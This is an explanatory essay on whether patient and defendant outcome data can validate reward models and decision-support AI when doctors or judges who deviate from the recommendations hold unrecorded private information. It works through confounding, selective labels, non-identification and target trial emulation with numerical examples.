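# Can Outcome Data Validate a Reward Model When the People Who Deviate From It Know Things It Does Not?

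## What would it mean to validate a reward model with outcomes?

A reward model is a learned function that scores how good an action is in a recorded situation. A hospital's decision-support system can use one to recommend the treatment that scores highest, and a doctor then decides what to do. Similar systems advise judges on bail and loan officers on credit. Validating such a model with outcomes means checking its scores against what later happened to the patients, defendants or borrowers. The most informative cases seem to be those where the professional departed from the recommendation. A bad outcome in such a case may mean that the professional was wrong, and a good one that the model was.

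In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They propose training a reward model on clinicians' overrides, treating each one as an expert's judgment that another action was better. They would then check the model against later patient outcomes and reject it if the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes. Whether outcomes can justify accepting or rejecting the model depends a good deal on why the clinicians deviated, and the reason is often missing from the data.

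### One patient, two endings

The main example in Singh and colleagues' paper is a 67-year-old with heart failure who sees a primary care clinician. Guidelines favour an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospitalisation for heart failure by about 26%, and the system recommends starting it. Suppose the patient mentions during the visit that they have stopped taking the tablets listed on their chart, a detail taken from another of the paper's examples. The clinician decides to deal with that first and does not prescribe the new drug. The outcome is whether the patient is hospitalised within ninety days.

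The patient's outcome doesn't settle whether the doctor or the model was right. If the patient has ended up in hospital, withholding the drug may have been a mistake. But someone who takes none of their tablets was at high risk of that anyway, and might not have taken the new drug either. If the patient has stayed well, the doctor may have been right, or the patient may have been lucky and would have stayed well on the drug too.

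### Terms and notation

The record, X, is the information about a case that both the AI and a later analyst can see. In the example, it consists of the age, diagnosis, laboratory values and list of prescriptions. Private information, U, is what the human knows about the case that is not in the record, which in the example is the remark about the tablets. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, divide what a bail judge knows in much the same way but call the private part V.

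Private information can be a plain fact that nobody is hiding. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a reporting standard for drug research, lists information that insurance and billing data may leave out, including why the doctor prescribed the drug, what the patient wanted, how severe the disease was, and whether the patient had a contraindication (a reason the drug would be unsafe for them). Even when a doctor has typed the contraindication into a free-text note, the analyst may not have access to the note.

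A is the action taken and Y is the outcome, scored so that higher is better, for example 1 for ninety days out of hospital and 0 otherwise. Each case also has potential outcomes, where Y(a) is the outcome it would have under action a. Before the doctor decides, either Y(drug) or Y(no drug) could be observed, but the decision reveals only one of them. For this patient, the data contain Y(no drug). Judging whether the doctor erred would also require Y(drug), which can never be observed.

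A deviation is any case in which the human's action differs from the one the AI recommends or would have recommended. An override is a deviation by a human who saw the recommendation. Some deviations are not overrides, because a model can be run on old decisions that were made without it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes this point about loan officers. Similarly, an analyst can run a new model over medical charts from ten years ago and count the deviations, but none of them are overrides because the doctors never saw the model's recommendations.

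*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in a random subset of bail hearings. The tool predicts risks and a fixed formula turns the predictions into advice, so it is not a reward model in the narrow sense, but the same questions arise. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of the hearings where the judge did not see it and about 25% of those where the judge did. Only the differences in the second group are overrides, because there the judge had seen the recommendation.

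### Why comparing outcomes directly goes wrong

The obvious analysis, comparing patients whose doctors followed the recommendation with patients whose doctors did not, is subject to confounding by indication, which is bias that arises because the reason for choosing an action also affects the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a standard example involving COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkiller. Patients at raised risk of bleeding in the gut are more likely than others to get these drugs, and they are also more likely to bleed whatever they take. The drugs can therefore be associated with bleeding in the data even if they cause none.

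In the heart-failure case, patients who have stopped their tablets have poor prospects, so if doctors withhold the drug from them, withholding will look harmful and the model will look right. A different remark from the patient could reverse the bias. If doctors withhold the drug because patients report feeling much better than their charts suggest, the untreated patients will do well and the deviations will look wiser than they were. Without U, the analyst does not know which of these is happening, or how much of each.

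A further difficulty in some settings is that many cases have no useful outcome at all. Selective labels are outcomes that can be observed only when the human made a particular decision. D'Amour ran into them as a graduate student, advising a company on microloans. When the loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower defaulted, as the AI predicted. It had no such check for applicants the AI would have approved but the officer had refused, because they never received a loan. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. Its example is bail, where a defendant can fail to return to court only if the judge releases them.

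Selective labels leave us without outcomes for refused applicants, and it is risky to guess them from the outcomes of approved applicants with the same paperwork. Loan officers also respond to private information that nobody records, which D'Amour calls "intangibles", so the two groups may differ in ways the paperwork does not show.

### Why people deviate

There are at least four reasons for deviating, and only one of them is private information.

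The human may know something that isn't in the record, as with the tablets, or may have the same facts as the model and weigh them differently, for better or worse. For the second case, Singh and colleagues give the example of an experienced internist who rejects the SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is 5.6, a high value that the system also had.

The human may also have a different goal. Where insurers pay a fee for each service, referring the patient to a cardiologist generates billable visits and reduces the primary care doctor's liability. According to Angelova and colleagues, a bail judge may accept the algorithm's predictions but prefer a different release rate.

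Sometimes the human cannot carry out the advice. Singh and colleagues describe a nurse practitioner, two years out of training, who knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started anyone on it alone, so refers the patient to someone else. In other cases the visit is too short, or clinic protocol requires a cardiologist to sign off first.

These reasons affect how to interpret the outcomes. If the doctor and the model had the same facts, comparing patients with the same record might show which of them weighed those facts better. If the doctor had a different goal, the doctor may have knowingly accepted a worse Y. If the nurse practitioner lacked the skill, Y(drug) under the nurse practitioner may differ from Y(drug) under an experienced internist, and it is then unclear which of the two the model's score is supposed to predict.

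The data rarely record why someone deviated from a recommendation. Singh and colleagues would infer the type of each override from patterns, such as whether a clinician repeatedly rejects the same kind of advice. More generally, Rambachan (2022) argues in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that systematic mistakes are hard to detect because researchers know neither the preferences of decision-makers nor the information they had. Agreement can be just as hard to interpret. Another of Singh and colleagues' clinicians accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, so her acceptances are little evidence that the recommendations are good.

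### Four quantities

"Validating the reward model" could mean estimating any of four quantities. Below, E[...] stands for an average, and r(X) is the action the model recommends for record X.

Validating a reward model with outcomes could mean checking whether it ranks actions correctly for cases with the same record. For a patient with chart X, E[Y(a) | X] is the average outcome if everyone with that chart were given action a. The model ranks correctly if the action it scores highest also has the highest average. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) calls the rule that always picks the action with the highest average the optimal regime for the recorded variables. If the action is prescribing tablets, the average includes patients who take them and patients who don't, in the proportions found among people with that chart. The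 drug can therefore be the best choice on average for these patients and still be useless to one who won't take it.

Validation could also mean estimating the average outcome if people always followed the AI, E[Y(r(X))]. Because this averages over all cases, a model can score well even if it misranks the options for a rare kind of patient. Reinforcement-learning researchers would call this off-policy evaluation, which means judging one decision rule using data produced by another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that using this term does not supply the assumptions needed to interpret the result causally. One of them is that the recorded history accounts for whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome, and private information violates it.

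Stensrud and colleagues prove that a model with a perfect ranking must do at least as well as the doctors if there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that once the record is known, the doctor's choice gives no further information about the patient's prospects. This guarantee no longer holds when doctors act on private information. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) explains that human decision-makers may be tailoring treatment to characteristics missing from the algorithm's data.

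Then there is the question most people probably have in mind, whether deviating helped the cases in which it happened:

E[Y(A) − Y(r(X)) | A ≠ r(X)]

The first term is in the data. The second is the outcome those patients would have had if the doctor had gone along with the model, and it is missing for every one of them. To see how this differs from the ranking question, fix a chart X, write r for the action the model recommends for it, and let p be the share of patients with that chart whose doctors did what the model recommends. Then

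E[Y(r) | X] = p × E[Y(r) | X, followed] + (1 − p) × E[Y(r) | X, deviated]

Whether a ranking is correct depends on the left-hand side, while a judgment on the deviations depends on the last average on the right, and the two can favour different actions. A randomised trial in the same population could supply the left-hand side. One could then subtract the contribution of the patients whose doctors followed the recommendation, since their outcomes are on file, and solve for the last average. Stensrud and colleagues rely on this step when the choice is between two actions. Their example is admission to intensive care, where they suggest asking the physician "if you were to choose, would you transfer the patient to an ICU?" and using the answer in the decision rule alongside the record.

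Current practice and always following the AI differ only in the cases where the human deviated. The gap between their average outcomes is therefore the average benefit of deviating multiplied by how often people deviate.

The last quantity is how much showing the advice improves human decisions. Measuring it means comparing the outcome when a human sees the recommendation with the outcome when the same human decides the same case without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, stress that an algorithm's accuracy on benchmark data does not show this. Good advice can make no difference because the tool presents it badly, and its effect can change over time as users come to rely on it or ignore it. Advice can also influence people for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic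 Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which Albright interprets as recommendations changing the consequences a judge faces for deciding one way or the other.

Evidence about one of these quantities doesn't settle the others. If a trial showed that the drug is best on average for patients with this chart, the reward model would have ranked the options correctly. The doctor who withheld the drug could still have been right, because the trial averaged over patients regardless of what they told their doctors. If the deviations turned out to have helped, that would not show that the model scored the chart wrongly, and retraining it to withhold the drug from everyone with the same chart could make it worse. A model that would beat unaided doctors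 if they always followed it doesn't help patients when doctors ignore it. It could even harm patients if seeing its recommendation leads doctors to drop the deviations that were helping.

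## Why can the same outcomes support opposite verdicts?

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same record, X, and the AI recommends a treatment for all of them. The doctors give the treatment to 800, of whom 720 (90%) do well. They override the recommendation for the other 200, of whom 120 (60%) do well. Overriding therefore looks 30 percentage points worse than following the advice. This comparison is cleaner than most real ones because the patients' records are identical, so nothing on the chart, such as age or diagnosis, can explain the gap.

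### Two explanations for one set of results

To judge the overrides, an analyst would need to know how many of the 200 would have done well on the treatment. Nobody observed that, because none of the 200 received it.

In Case A, the 200 patients have a contraindication that isn't in the record, but their doctors discovered it by talking to them. Only 80 of them (40%) would have done well on the treatment. Without it, 120 (60%) did, so overriding raised the share who did well by 20 percentage points.

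In Case B, the 200 patients seemed frail to their doctors, who overestimated how badly frail people tolerate the treatment. 160 of the patients (80%) would have done well on it, so the overrides lowered the share who did well by 20 percentage points.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients who did well | 720 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Untreated patients who did well | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
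| Untreated patients who would have done well on the treatment | 80 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Effect of overriding on those 200 | +20 points | −20 points |
| Share of all 1,000 doing well if doctors always followed the AI | 80% | 88% |

The data include only the top two rows, which are the same in both cases. Under the doctors' actual decisions, 84% of the patients did well. Banning overrides would lower that to 80% in Case A and raise it to 88% in Case B. Any number from 0 to 200 would fit the data as well as 80 or 160 does, and narrowing that range requires an assumption about how strong the private information could be.

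Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, describe the same problem for algorithmic policies in general. If q is the share of the 200 who would have done well on the treatment, always following the AI gives

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × q

The data supply the 90%, but the analyst has to fill in q. The standard approach is to assume no unmeasured confounding, also called ignorability. Under this assumption, q is 90%, the same as for the treated patients, so the analyst predicts that 90% of patients would do well if doctors always followed the AI. That prediction is 10 points too high in Case A and 2 points too high in Case B. Jung and colleagues warn that when past decisions depended on unrecorded factors, the predicted and actual effects of an algorithmic policy "can diverge sharply".

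### What the 30-point gap is made of

With r again standing for the recommended action, the observed outcome for patients whose doctors followed the advice is Y(r). Adding and subtracting E[Y(r) | deviated, X] then splits the observed gap into two terms:

E[Y | deviated, X] − E[Y | followed, X]
= E[Y − Y(r) | deviated, X] (the effect of deviating)
\+ E[Y(r) | deviated, X] − E[Y(r) | followed, X] (the selection term)

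The selection term is the gap that would have remained if every patient had received the recommended action. It comes entirely from differences between the patients.

In Case A, the effect of deviating is +20 and the selection term is 40 − 90 = −50. In Case B, the effect is −20 and the selection term is 80 − 90 = −10. The data contain only the sum of the two terms, which is −30 in both cases.

A textbook chapter, *The Experimental Ideal*, derives the same split and applies it to whether hospitals make people healthier. In a 2005 US survey, people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 for excellent to 5 for poor. Everyone else averaged 2.07. People who go to hospital are probably less healthy to begin with, so the gap doesn't show that hospitals make people sicker. The chapter points out that this selection could be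 large enough to hide a real benefit.

This problem is called non-identification. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) calls two possible explanations observationally equivalent if no amount of observational data can distinguish them. A quantity is identifiable only if it has the same value under every equivalent explanation. Cases A and B are equivalent, but the effect of overriding is +20 in one and −20 in the other, so we cannot judge the overrides from outcomes like these.

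### The bias can run either way

A rule of thumb can't reliably correct for selection, because the selection term can be negative or positive. In Cases A and B, it would at least push the estimate in the right direction to assume that overrides are usually better than they look because doctors override for the difficult patients. But the selection term would be positive for the heart-failure patients who felt better than their charts suggested, so the same assumption would push the estimate in the wrong direction.

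Suppose the doctors withhold the treatment from 200 patients who are visibly recovering on their own. Of these, 190 (95%) do well, compared with 90% of the treated patients, so overriding looks 5 points better than following the advice. If 198 of them (99%) would have done well on the treatment, overriding lowered their success rate by 4 points. The comparison still favors overriding because it includes a selection term of +9, the difference between the 99% of these patients who would have done well on the treatment and the 90% of treated patients who did.

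Both kinds of bias appear in work on medical data. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues trained a system on records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They found that the learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment, because the level of treatment patients received was confounded with their risk of dying. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (2018) gives an example of the opposite bias, in which patients must see a physician, have lab tests and obtain a prescription to get a treatment. "Dutiful" patients are more likely to do this than "negligent" ones, and they also look after their health in other ways. They would do better than negligent patients with or without the treatment, so the treatment looks better than it is.

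Even when doctors behave the same way, their deviations from the model can look harmful or beneficial depending on what it recommends. Suppose doctors treat more aggressively when a patient looks sicker than the chart suggests. If the model recommends mild treatment for everyone with that chart, the deviations are the aggressively treated patients, and deviating will look harmful because these patients were sicker to begin with. If the model recommends aggressive treatment for everyone with that chart, the deviations are the patients who seemed well enough to go without it, and deviating will look beneficial.

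The problem also arises outside medicine. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, describe a driving dataset that leaves out road or weather conditions, which can affect both whether a driver brakes and whether an accident follows. If drivers brake more on icy roads, an analyst without data on ice may conclude that braking causes accidents.

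The size of the bias is as hard to guess as its direction. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), selection terms can be arbitrarily large without randomisation, especially when the outcome has no upper or lower limit. A yes-or-no outcome limits them, but not by much. In the 1,000-patient example, the selection term could be anything from −90 to +10 points.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

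With 1,000 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the 30-point gap runs from about 23 to 37 points. With a million patients in the same proportions, it would run from about 29.8 to 30.2. Cases A and B would still fit equally well, because each implies a gap of exactly 30 points. The hospital survey had nearly 98,000 respondents, and the difference in health was about 59 times its standard error. That rules out chance, but it doesn't help determine whether the hospitals or the selection of patients caused the difference.

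In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) separate statistical uncertainty, which includes error from a limited sample, from causal uncertainty, which comes from assumptions that the data cannot verify. A larger sample does not reduce causal uncertainty, though measuring a previously missing factor may reduce it. They also note that no test on the data can establish ignorability. A hospital with an inconclusive result may be tempted to wait for another year of records. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) proposes a method for detecting when more records would not resolve the uncertainty. It separates the uncertainty due to a small sample from the uncertainty that would remain with infinite data, so that investigators know when to measure new variables or run a randomised trial instead.

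Testing the model on held-out data, meaning records kept aside during training, does not solve the problem either. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on a random half of the 1,000 patients, and it learns to score treatment at about 90% and no treatment at about 60%. In the other half, about 90% of the treated patients and 60% of the untreated ones do well, so the model accurately predicts what happens to the patients whom these doctors choose to treat or not to treat. But in Case A, its score for treatment is 10 points too high as an estimate of what would happen if everyone with this record got the treatment. The test cannot reveal this error because the same doctors, acting on the same private information, decided who was treated in both halves.

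More specialised checks have the same problem. Recommender systems choose what to show users, and companies often evaluate a new version on logs from an old one. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) uses synthetic data to show that hidden confounders can severely bias these evaluations while existing diagnostics fail to reveal the bias. The 1,000-patient example suggests that a better diagnostic wouldn't help much, because any check that uses only the records, actions and outcomes must give the same answer in Case A as in Case B.

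Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an example in which the missing information is known exactly. They recorded an expert program playing the video game Pong and trained other programs on the recordings, with the opponent's position masked. The expert tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return it, so the masked recordings make shots to the centre look more effective than they are. Testing on held-back expert games would not expose this, because centre shots succeed in those games too. The programs trained on the masked recordings never learned to play effectively. This is only weak evidence that the misleading recordings caused the failure, because a program that learned by playing the masked game directly also failed, so part of the difficulty came from not seeing the opponent.

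*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real intensive care records. In septic shock, guidelines call for more vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) as a patient's condition worsens, one sign of which is high blood lactate. But doctors also withdraw vasopressors from very sick patients when the goal of care changes from survival to comfort. Ren and Liao point out that the records have no label to distinguish these withdrawals from ordinary treatment decisions.

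Ren and Liao compared a model trained to imitate doctors' doses, which took the earlier doses as input, with a model of their own design, which did not. On held-out patients, the imitating model had a much smaller prediction error (0.0098 against 0.0742) and a slightly higher estimated policy value, the expected result of following its recommendations (65.3 against 63.4). They then raised only the lactate values in the test records. The imitating model's combined dose of fluids and vasopressors fell to about 15% below its starting level, then partly recovered at extreme lactate values. The other model's dose rose steadily, by about 10%.

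Ren and Liao conclude that the imitating model had learned the comfort-care withdrawals as if they were treatment for shock. This is plausible, but they inferred it, because the missing labels also prevented them from checking which patients had moved to comfort care. Their test also measures agreement with guidelines, not whether patients would have lived. Still, the model with the better held-out scores reduced treatment when guidelines recommended more, and the scores alone gave no reason to suspect this.

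### How the model and the doctors can both be right

Whether the model ranks the two actions correctly for this record is a separate question from whether the doctors were right to override. The answer also depends on how the 800 treated patients would have done without the treatment, which nobody observed either.

Suppose that in Case A, 640 of the 800 treated patients (80%) would have done well without the treatment. If nobody with this record got it, 640 + 120 = 760 patients would do well, or 76%. If everybody got it, 80% would. The model's ranking of treatment first is therefore correct. The doctors were also right to withhold it from the other 200, and 84% of patients did well under their decisions, more than if everybody or nobody had been treated. Treatment raises the share who do well by 10 points among the 800 and would lower it by 20 points among the 200, an average gain of 4 points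 across all patients with this record.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) states the distinction formally. The ideal decision depends on the average effect of treatment given both X and the human's private information U, but an algorithm without U can only use the average effect given X. In Case A, the average effect is +4 given X alone and −20 given X and the contraindication. The doctors' decisions for the 200 patients differ from the model's recommendations, but each is correct given the information behind it.

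If the hospital responded to these successful overrides by retraining the model to favour withholding, and doctors then followed its advice for everyone with this record, the share doing well would fall to 76%. When a clinician overrides because of patient information that the system lacks, Singh and colleagues would add that information to the record. They would update the reward model from an override only when the clinician had the same information as the system and disagreed.

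Even a perfect experiment would not make the model a better guide than the doctors in Case A. Random assignment would reveal the true averages of 80% and 76% and rule out Case B, but if the hospital then treated everyone, its patients would do worse than they do now. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* makes the same point about treatment rules in general, including those learned from large, perfectly run randomised experiments.

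Doctors with private information may not use it well, though. Stensrud and colleagues prove that a rule based on both the record and the doctor's intended choice can do at least as well as the best rule based on the record alone. In Case A, that rule would follow the doctor's choice and keep the 84%. In Case B, assuming again that the treatment helps the 800, it would treat everyone whatever the doctor intended and reach 88%.

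Sometimes the best rule is to do the opposite of what the human intends. In Rawat's example, hidden factors influence both which of two slot machines a player picks and whether it pays out. Players win 15% of the time on whichever machine they choose. If someone assigned the machines at random, players would win 30% of the time on either. Assuming that half the players prefer each machine, those sent to the one they did not want must win 45% of the time. The casino's ordinary data don't show this, because players who choose for themselves win equally often on both machines.

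The model's ranking is no more certain than the verdict on the doctors. It depends on Case A's assumption that 80% of the 800 would have done well without treatment. If the true figure were 90%, 84% of all patients would do well if no one were treated, compared with 80% if everyone were. The model's ranking would then be wrong, but the doctors would still have been right to override the model, and the observed outcomes would be the same.

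Jung and colleagues construct a bail example in which information missing from the data reverses a ranking of defendants by risk. In a population of 1,000 defendants, 20% of the 400 young men would miss court if released, as would 5% of the 100 young women and 10% of the 500 older people. Judges demand bail from the young men and release everyone else, but the dataset records only defendants' ages. Among released defendants, 5% of the young and 10% of the old miss court, so a model trained on them ranks older people as riskier, even though 17% of all the young people would miss court if released.

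They regard this as an extreme case and argue that rankings often stay the same in practice. They prove that groups keep the same ranking by risk if judges release everyone below a fixed level of risk and if risk follows a bell curve with the same spread in every group. They also ran a simulation based on 165,055 real bail cases, in which they generated both possible outcomes for each defendant and then hid most of the recorded characteristics. Release rules learned only from the released defendants performed almost identically to rules learned from everyone.

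This is good evidence that hidden information need not ruin a ranking of people by risk. But Jung and colleagues hid only information that was in the dataset, so their simulation leaves out anything a judge might notice in court that was never recorded, such as a defendant's demeanour. Treatment models also differ because they have to compare two actions for the same patient, and ranking patients correctly by risk does not show which action is better for any of them.

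## How much does target trial emulation repair?

Private information is one of several things that can bias a comparison between followed and overridden cases. Analysts can also introduce bias by starting follow-up at different times for the two groups, or by grouping patients according to something that happened after follow-up began. Target trial emulation is a way to avoid these mistakes. The analyst writes the protocol for the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then follows it as closely as the records allow. Gutman and colleagues take the idea from Hernán and Robins and adapt it to systems that recommend treatments.

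### Writing down the trial

The example with the most data comes from septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may then add a second, vasopressin. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, explain that guidelines recommend vasopressin when the response to norepinephrine is inadequate but give no evidence-based threshold, so practice varies a lot.

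Suppose a model advises every hour whether to start vasopressin. A trial that compares following all its advice with leaving the decision to the clinician could look like this.

| Part of the protocol | Randomised trial | Emulation from records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults in septic shock who are on norepinephrine and have not yet had vasopressin | The same, using only what the record held at that hour |
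| Strategies | Start vasopressin in the hour the model first recommends it and not before, or start whenever the clinician chooses | The same, after running the model on the old records |
| Assignment | By lot | Every patient enters both arms, as two copies |
| Time zero | The first hour in which the model advises either starting or waiting | The same hour |
| Follow-up | From time zero to death or day 28 | The same |
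| Outcome | Alive at day 28 | The same, from hospital and death records |
| Contrast | Difference between the arms in the share alive | The same |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as the lottery formed them | Drop copies when they deviate and weight the rest |

Time zero is the part of the trial protocol that analysts most easily get wrong. Gutman and colleagues want the system to address a single decision at a well-defined point in the clinical workflow, because the hospital would consult it then and could give it only the information that already existed. Fixing that point also limits the search for confounders to what the doctor could have known at the time. Hourly advice is hard to fit to this rule because each hour brings a new decision and new information.

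In the VASSPR trial, which Peltan and colleagues describe, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate each month between starting vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose (0.1 µg/kg/min) and at a high one (0.4). Patients are assigned to the strategy in force at their hospital when they first qualified, regardless of their later treatment. Clinicians may still depart from the assigned threshold for an individual patient. The trial therefore estimates the effect of a hospital adopting a threshold, which is a different quantity from the effect of everyone obeying it. An emulation that estimates the effect of strict obedience could disagree with such a trial even if both were correct.

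### Errors the protocol prevents

Suppose a drug has no effect on 1,000 patients in shock. In the first six hours, before any doctor has started the drug, 100 of them die. At hour six, doctors give it to half of the 900 survivors, and 30% of each half later die. An analyst who sorts patients by whether they ever received the drug will find 135 deaths among 450 treated patients (30%) and 235 among 550 untreated ones (43%), so the drug will appear to cut mortality by 13 percentage points.

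Patients had to survive six hours to be treated, so every early death counted against not treating. Epidemiologists call those six hours immortal time. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, trace this bias to studies that fail to anchor treatment and follow-up to a common baseline. An evaluation of AI advice can make the same mistake if it puts a patient in the "followed" group only once the doctor acts on the AI's recommendation.

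A related problem arises when follow-up starts at the first dose for treated patients but at the onset of shock for everyone else, because the analyst is then comparing people at different stages of the illness.

Groups can also end up being defined by how patients fare later. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covers 155 patients in a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin only once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Mortality was 30.6% where doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% where they did not. But doctors also followed the protocol when they withheld vasopressin from patients who never reached the threshold. Only 54 patients received vasopressin, and the reported percentages imply that 19 of them got it too early. So at least 63 of the 98 patients in the adherent group never received the drug, because they never became ill enough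 to qualify for it. Whether a patient was counted as adherent therefore depended partly on how mild the illness turned out to be, which nobody knew at the start.

After adjusting for several measures of severity, de Nadal still found that the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) were 2.27 times as high with non-adherence, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.08 to 4.85. De Nadal warns that confounding by indication and time-dependent bias could explain some of this association. Adjustment can also introduce error if the analyst treats a later measurement as a baseline one. For example, if vasopressin lowers blood lactate, adjusting for lactate measured after the first dose removes part of any benefit of the drug from the estimate.

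### Cloning, censoring and weighting

In the example of the useless drug, a patient who dies at hour three has not yet shown which strategy they were on. To handle this by cloning, the analyst makes two copies of each record at time zero and assigns one to "start at hour six" and the other to "do not start". Each arm then has 1,000 patients, including the 100 who died early.

At hour six, each surviving patient's actual treatment departs from the strategy assigned to one of their copies. The 450 who received the drug no longer fit "do not start", so the analyst censors their copies in that arm, which means ending those copies' follow-up at that point. In the other arm, the analyst censors the copies of the 450 who did not receive the drug.

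Each arm has now lost half of its survivors. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by giving each remaining copy a weight of one divided by its chance of remaining. That chance was one in two, so each copy counts twice. The 135 later deaths become 270, and adding the 100 early ones gives each arm 370 deaths among 1,000 patients, so the drug correctly appears to have no effect.

The weights matter more when doctors' choices depend on the record. Suppose a model recommends a treatment for 500 patients with low lactate and 500 with high lactate. Doctors follow the advice for 400 of the low-lactate patients, of whom 90% do well, and for 100 of the high-lactate patients, of whom 50% do well. Overall, 82% of the patients whose doctors followed the advice do well. That figure overstates the advice's success because most of these patients had low lactate. Counting each low-lactate patient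 in this group 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) and each high-lactate patient five times (1 ÷ 0.2) restores the original mix and lowers the figure to 70%.

For a single decision, Hruza, Sjölander and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials*, give a formula that does this. With A for the action taken and r(X) for the recommended action, it is

E[Y(r(X))] = E[ Y × 1{A = r(X)} ÷ P(A = r(X) | X) ]

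The term 1{A = r(X)} equals 1 if the doctor did what the model recommends and 0 otherwise, so it censors patients whose doctors did something else. The denominator is the probability that a doctor would follow the recommendation for a patient with that record.

With hourly decisions, the analyst multiplies the hourly chances together and divides one by the product, so the weights can become very large. If doctors have a 95% chance of agreeing with the model each hour, 29% of copies are still in the "follow" arm after a day, and each counts about 3.4 times. After 120 hours only 0.2% remain, and each counts about 470 times, so one death can change the result substantially. Yang and colleagues recommend checking for extreme weights and, if there are any, restricting the question to patients for whom doctors choose both actions in practice.

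The "clinician decides" arm needs none of this, because every record is consistent with it and its result is the average outcome in the data. Hruza and colleagues call the difference between the two arms the clinical utility of the rule. They think researchers should report it instead of only asking which rule is best, because the best rule available may still be no better than what doctors already do. They warn that if practice changed while the data were accumulating, the historical average is the wrong comparison. They would also compare the rule with written guidelines, since a successful rule would at best become a guideline itself.

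Their simulations give some idea of how much data this takes. When the rule and standard care were equally good and the analyst had specified the probability model correctly, weighting was almost unbiased with 2,000 patients. With 200, it was wrong by about 9 percentage points on average, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 30% of the time.

### A flawless emulation of the 1,000 patients

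Target trial emulation is easy to apply to the 1,000 patients with identical records, whose doctors treated 800 and overrode the advice for 200. For each patient, there is one decision, follow-up starts at the recommendation, and the chance that the doctor follows the advice is 0.8.

In the "follow every recommendation" arm, the analyst censors the 200 overridden copies and counts each of the other 800 copies 1.25 times. The 720 copies with good outcomes then count as 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. In the "clinician decides" arm, 84% do well. If the analyst adds an arm in which nobody gets the treatment, only the 200 overridden copies remain, each counted five times, and 60% do well. The 90% and 60% are the same as the rates in the raw data.

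The emulation therefore predicts that following every recommendation would raise the share doing well by 6 points. The true effect would be a 4-point fall in Case A (the unrecorded contraindication) and a 4-point rise in Case B (the needless worry about frailty).

The analyst carried out the procedure correctly. Weighting uses the 800 treated patients to represent the 200 others, which is valid only if the two groups would have fared equally well on the treatment. Private information could make that false even among patients with the same record. In Case A, patients without a contraindication are used to represent patients with one.

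Suppose the hospital later adds the contraindication to the record. The doctors treated nobody who had it, so those patients had no chance of receiving the recommended treatment, and the formula would divide by zero. This is a failure of positivity, the requirement that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each action under study. The analyst still can't estimate what would have happened to the 200 patients if they had been treated, but can now see the problem in the data.

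Hruza and colleagues motivate their comparison by noting that doctors may choose treatments using information that researchers lack, yet their estimates assume no unmeasured confounding. Their model allows unrecorded factors to influence the choice of treatment only if those factors are unrelated to the patient's prospects once the record is known. A doctor's habits might meet this condition, but a patient's remark about a contraindication does not. The method therefore has to assume that doctors don't act on most of the knowledge that makes them worth comparing with a model.

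### From the AI Clinician to OVISS

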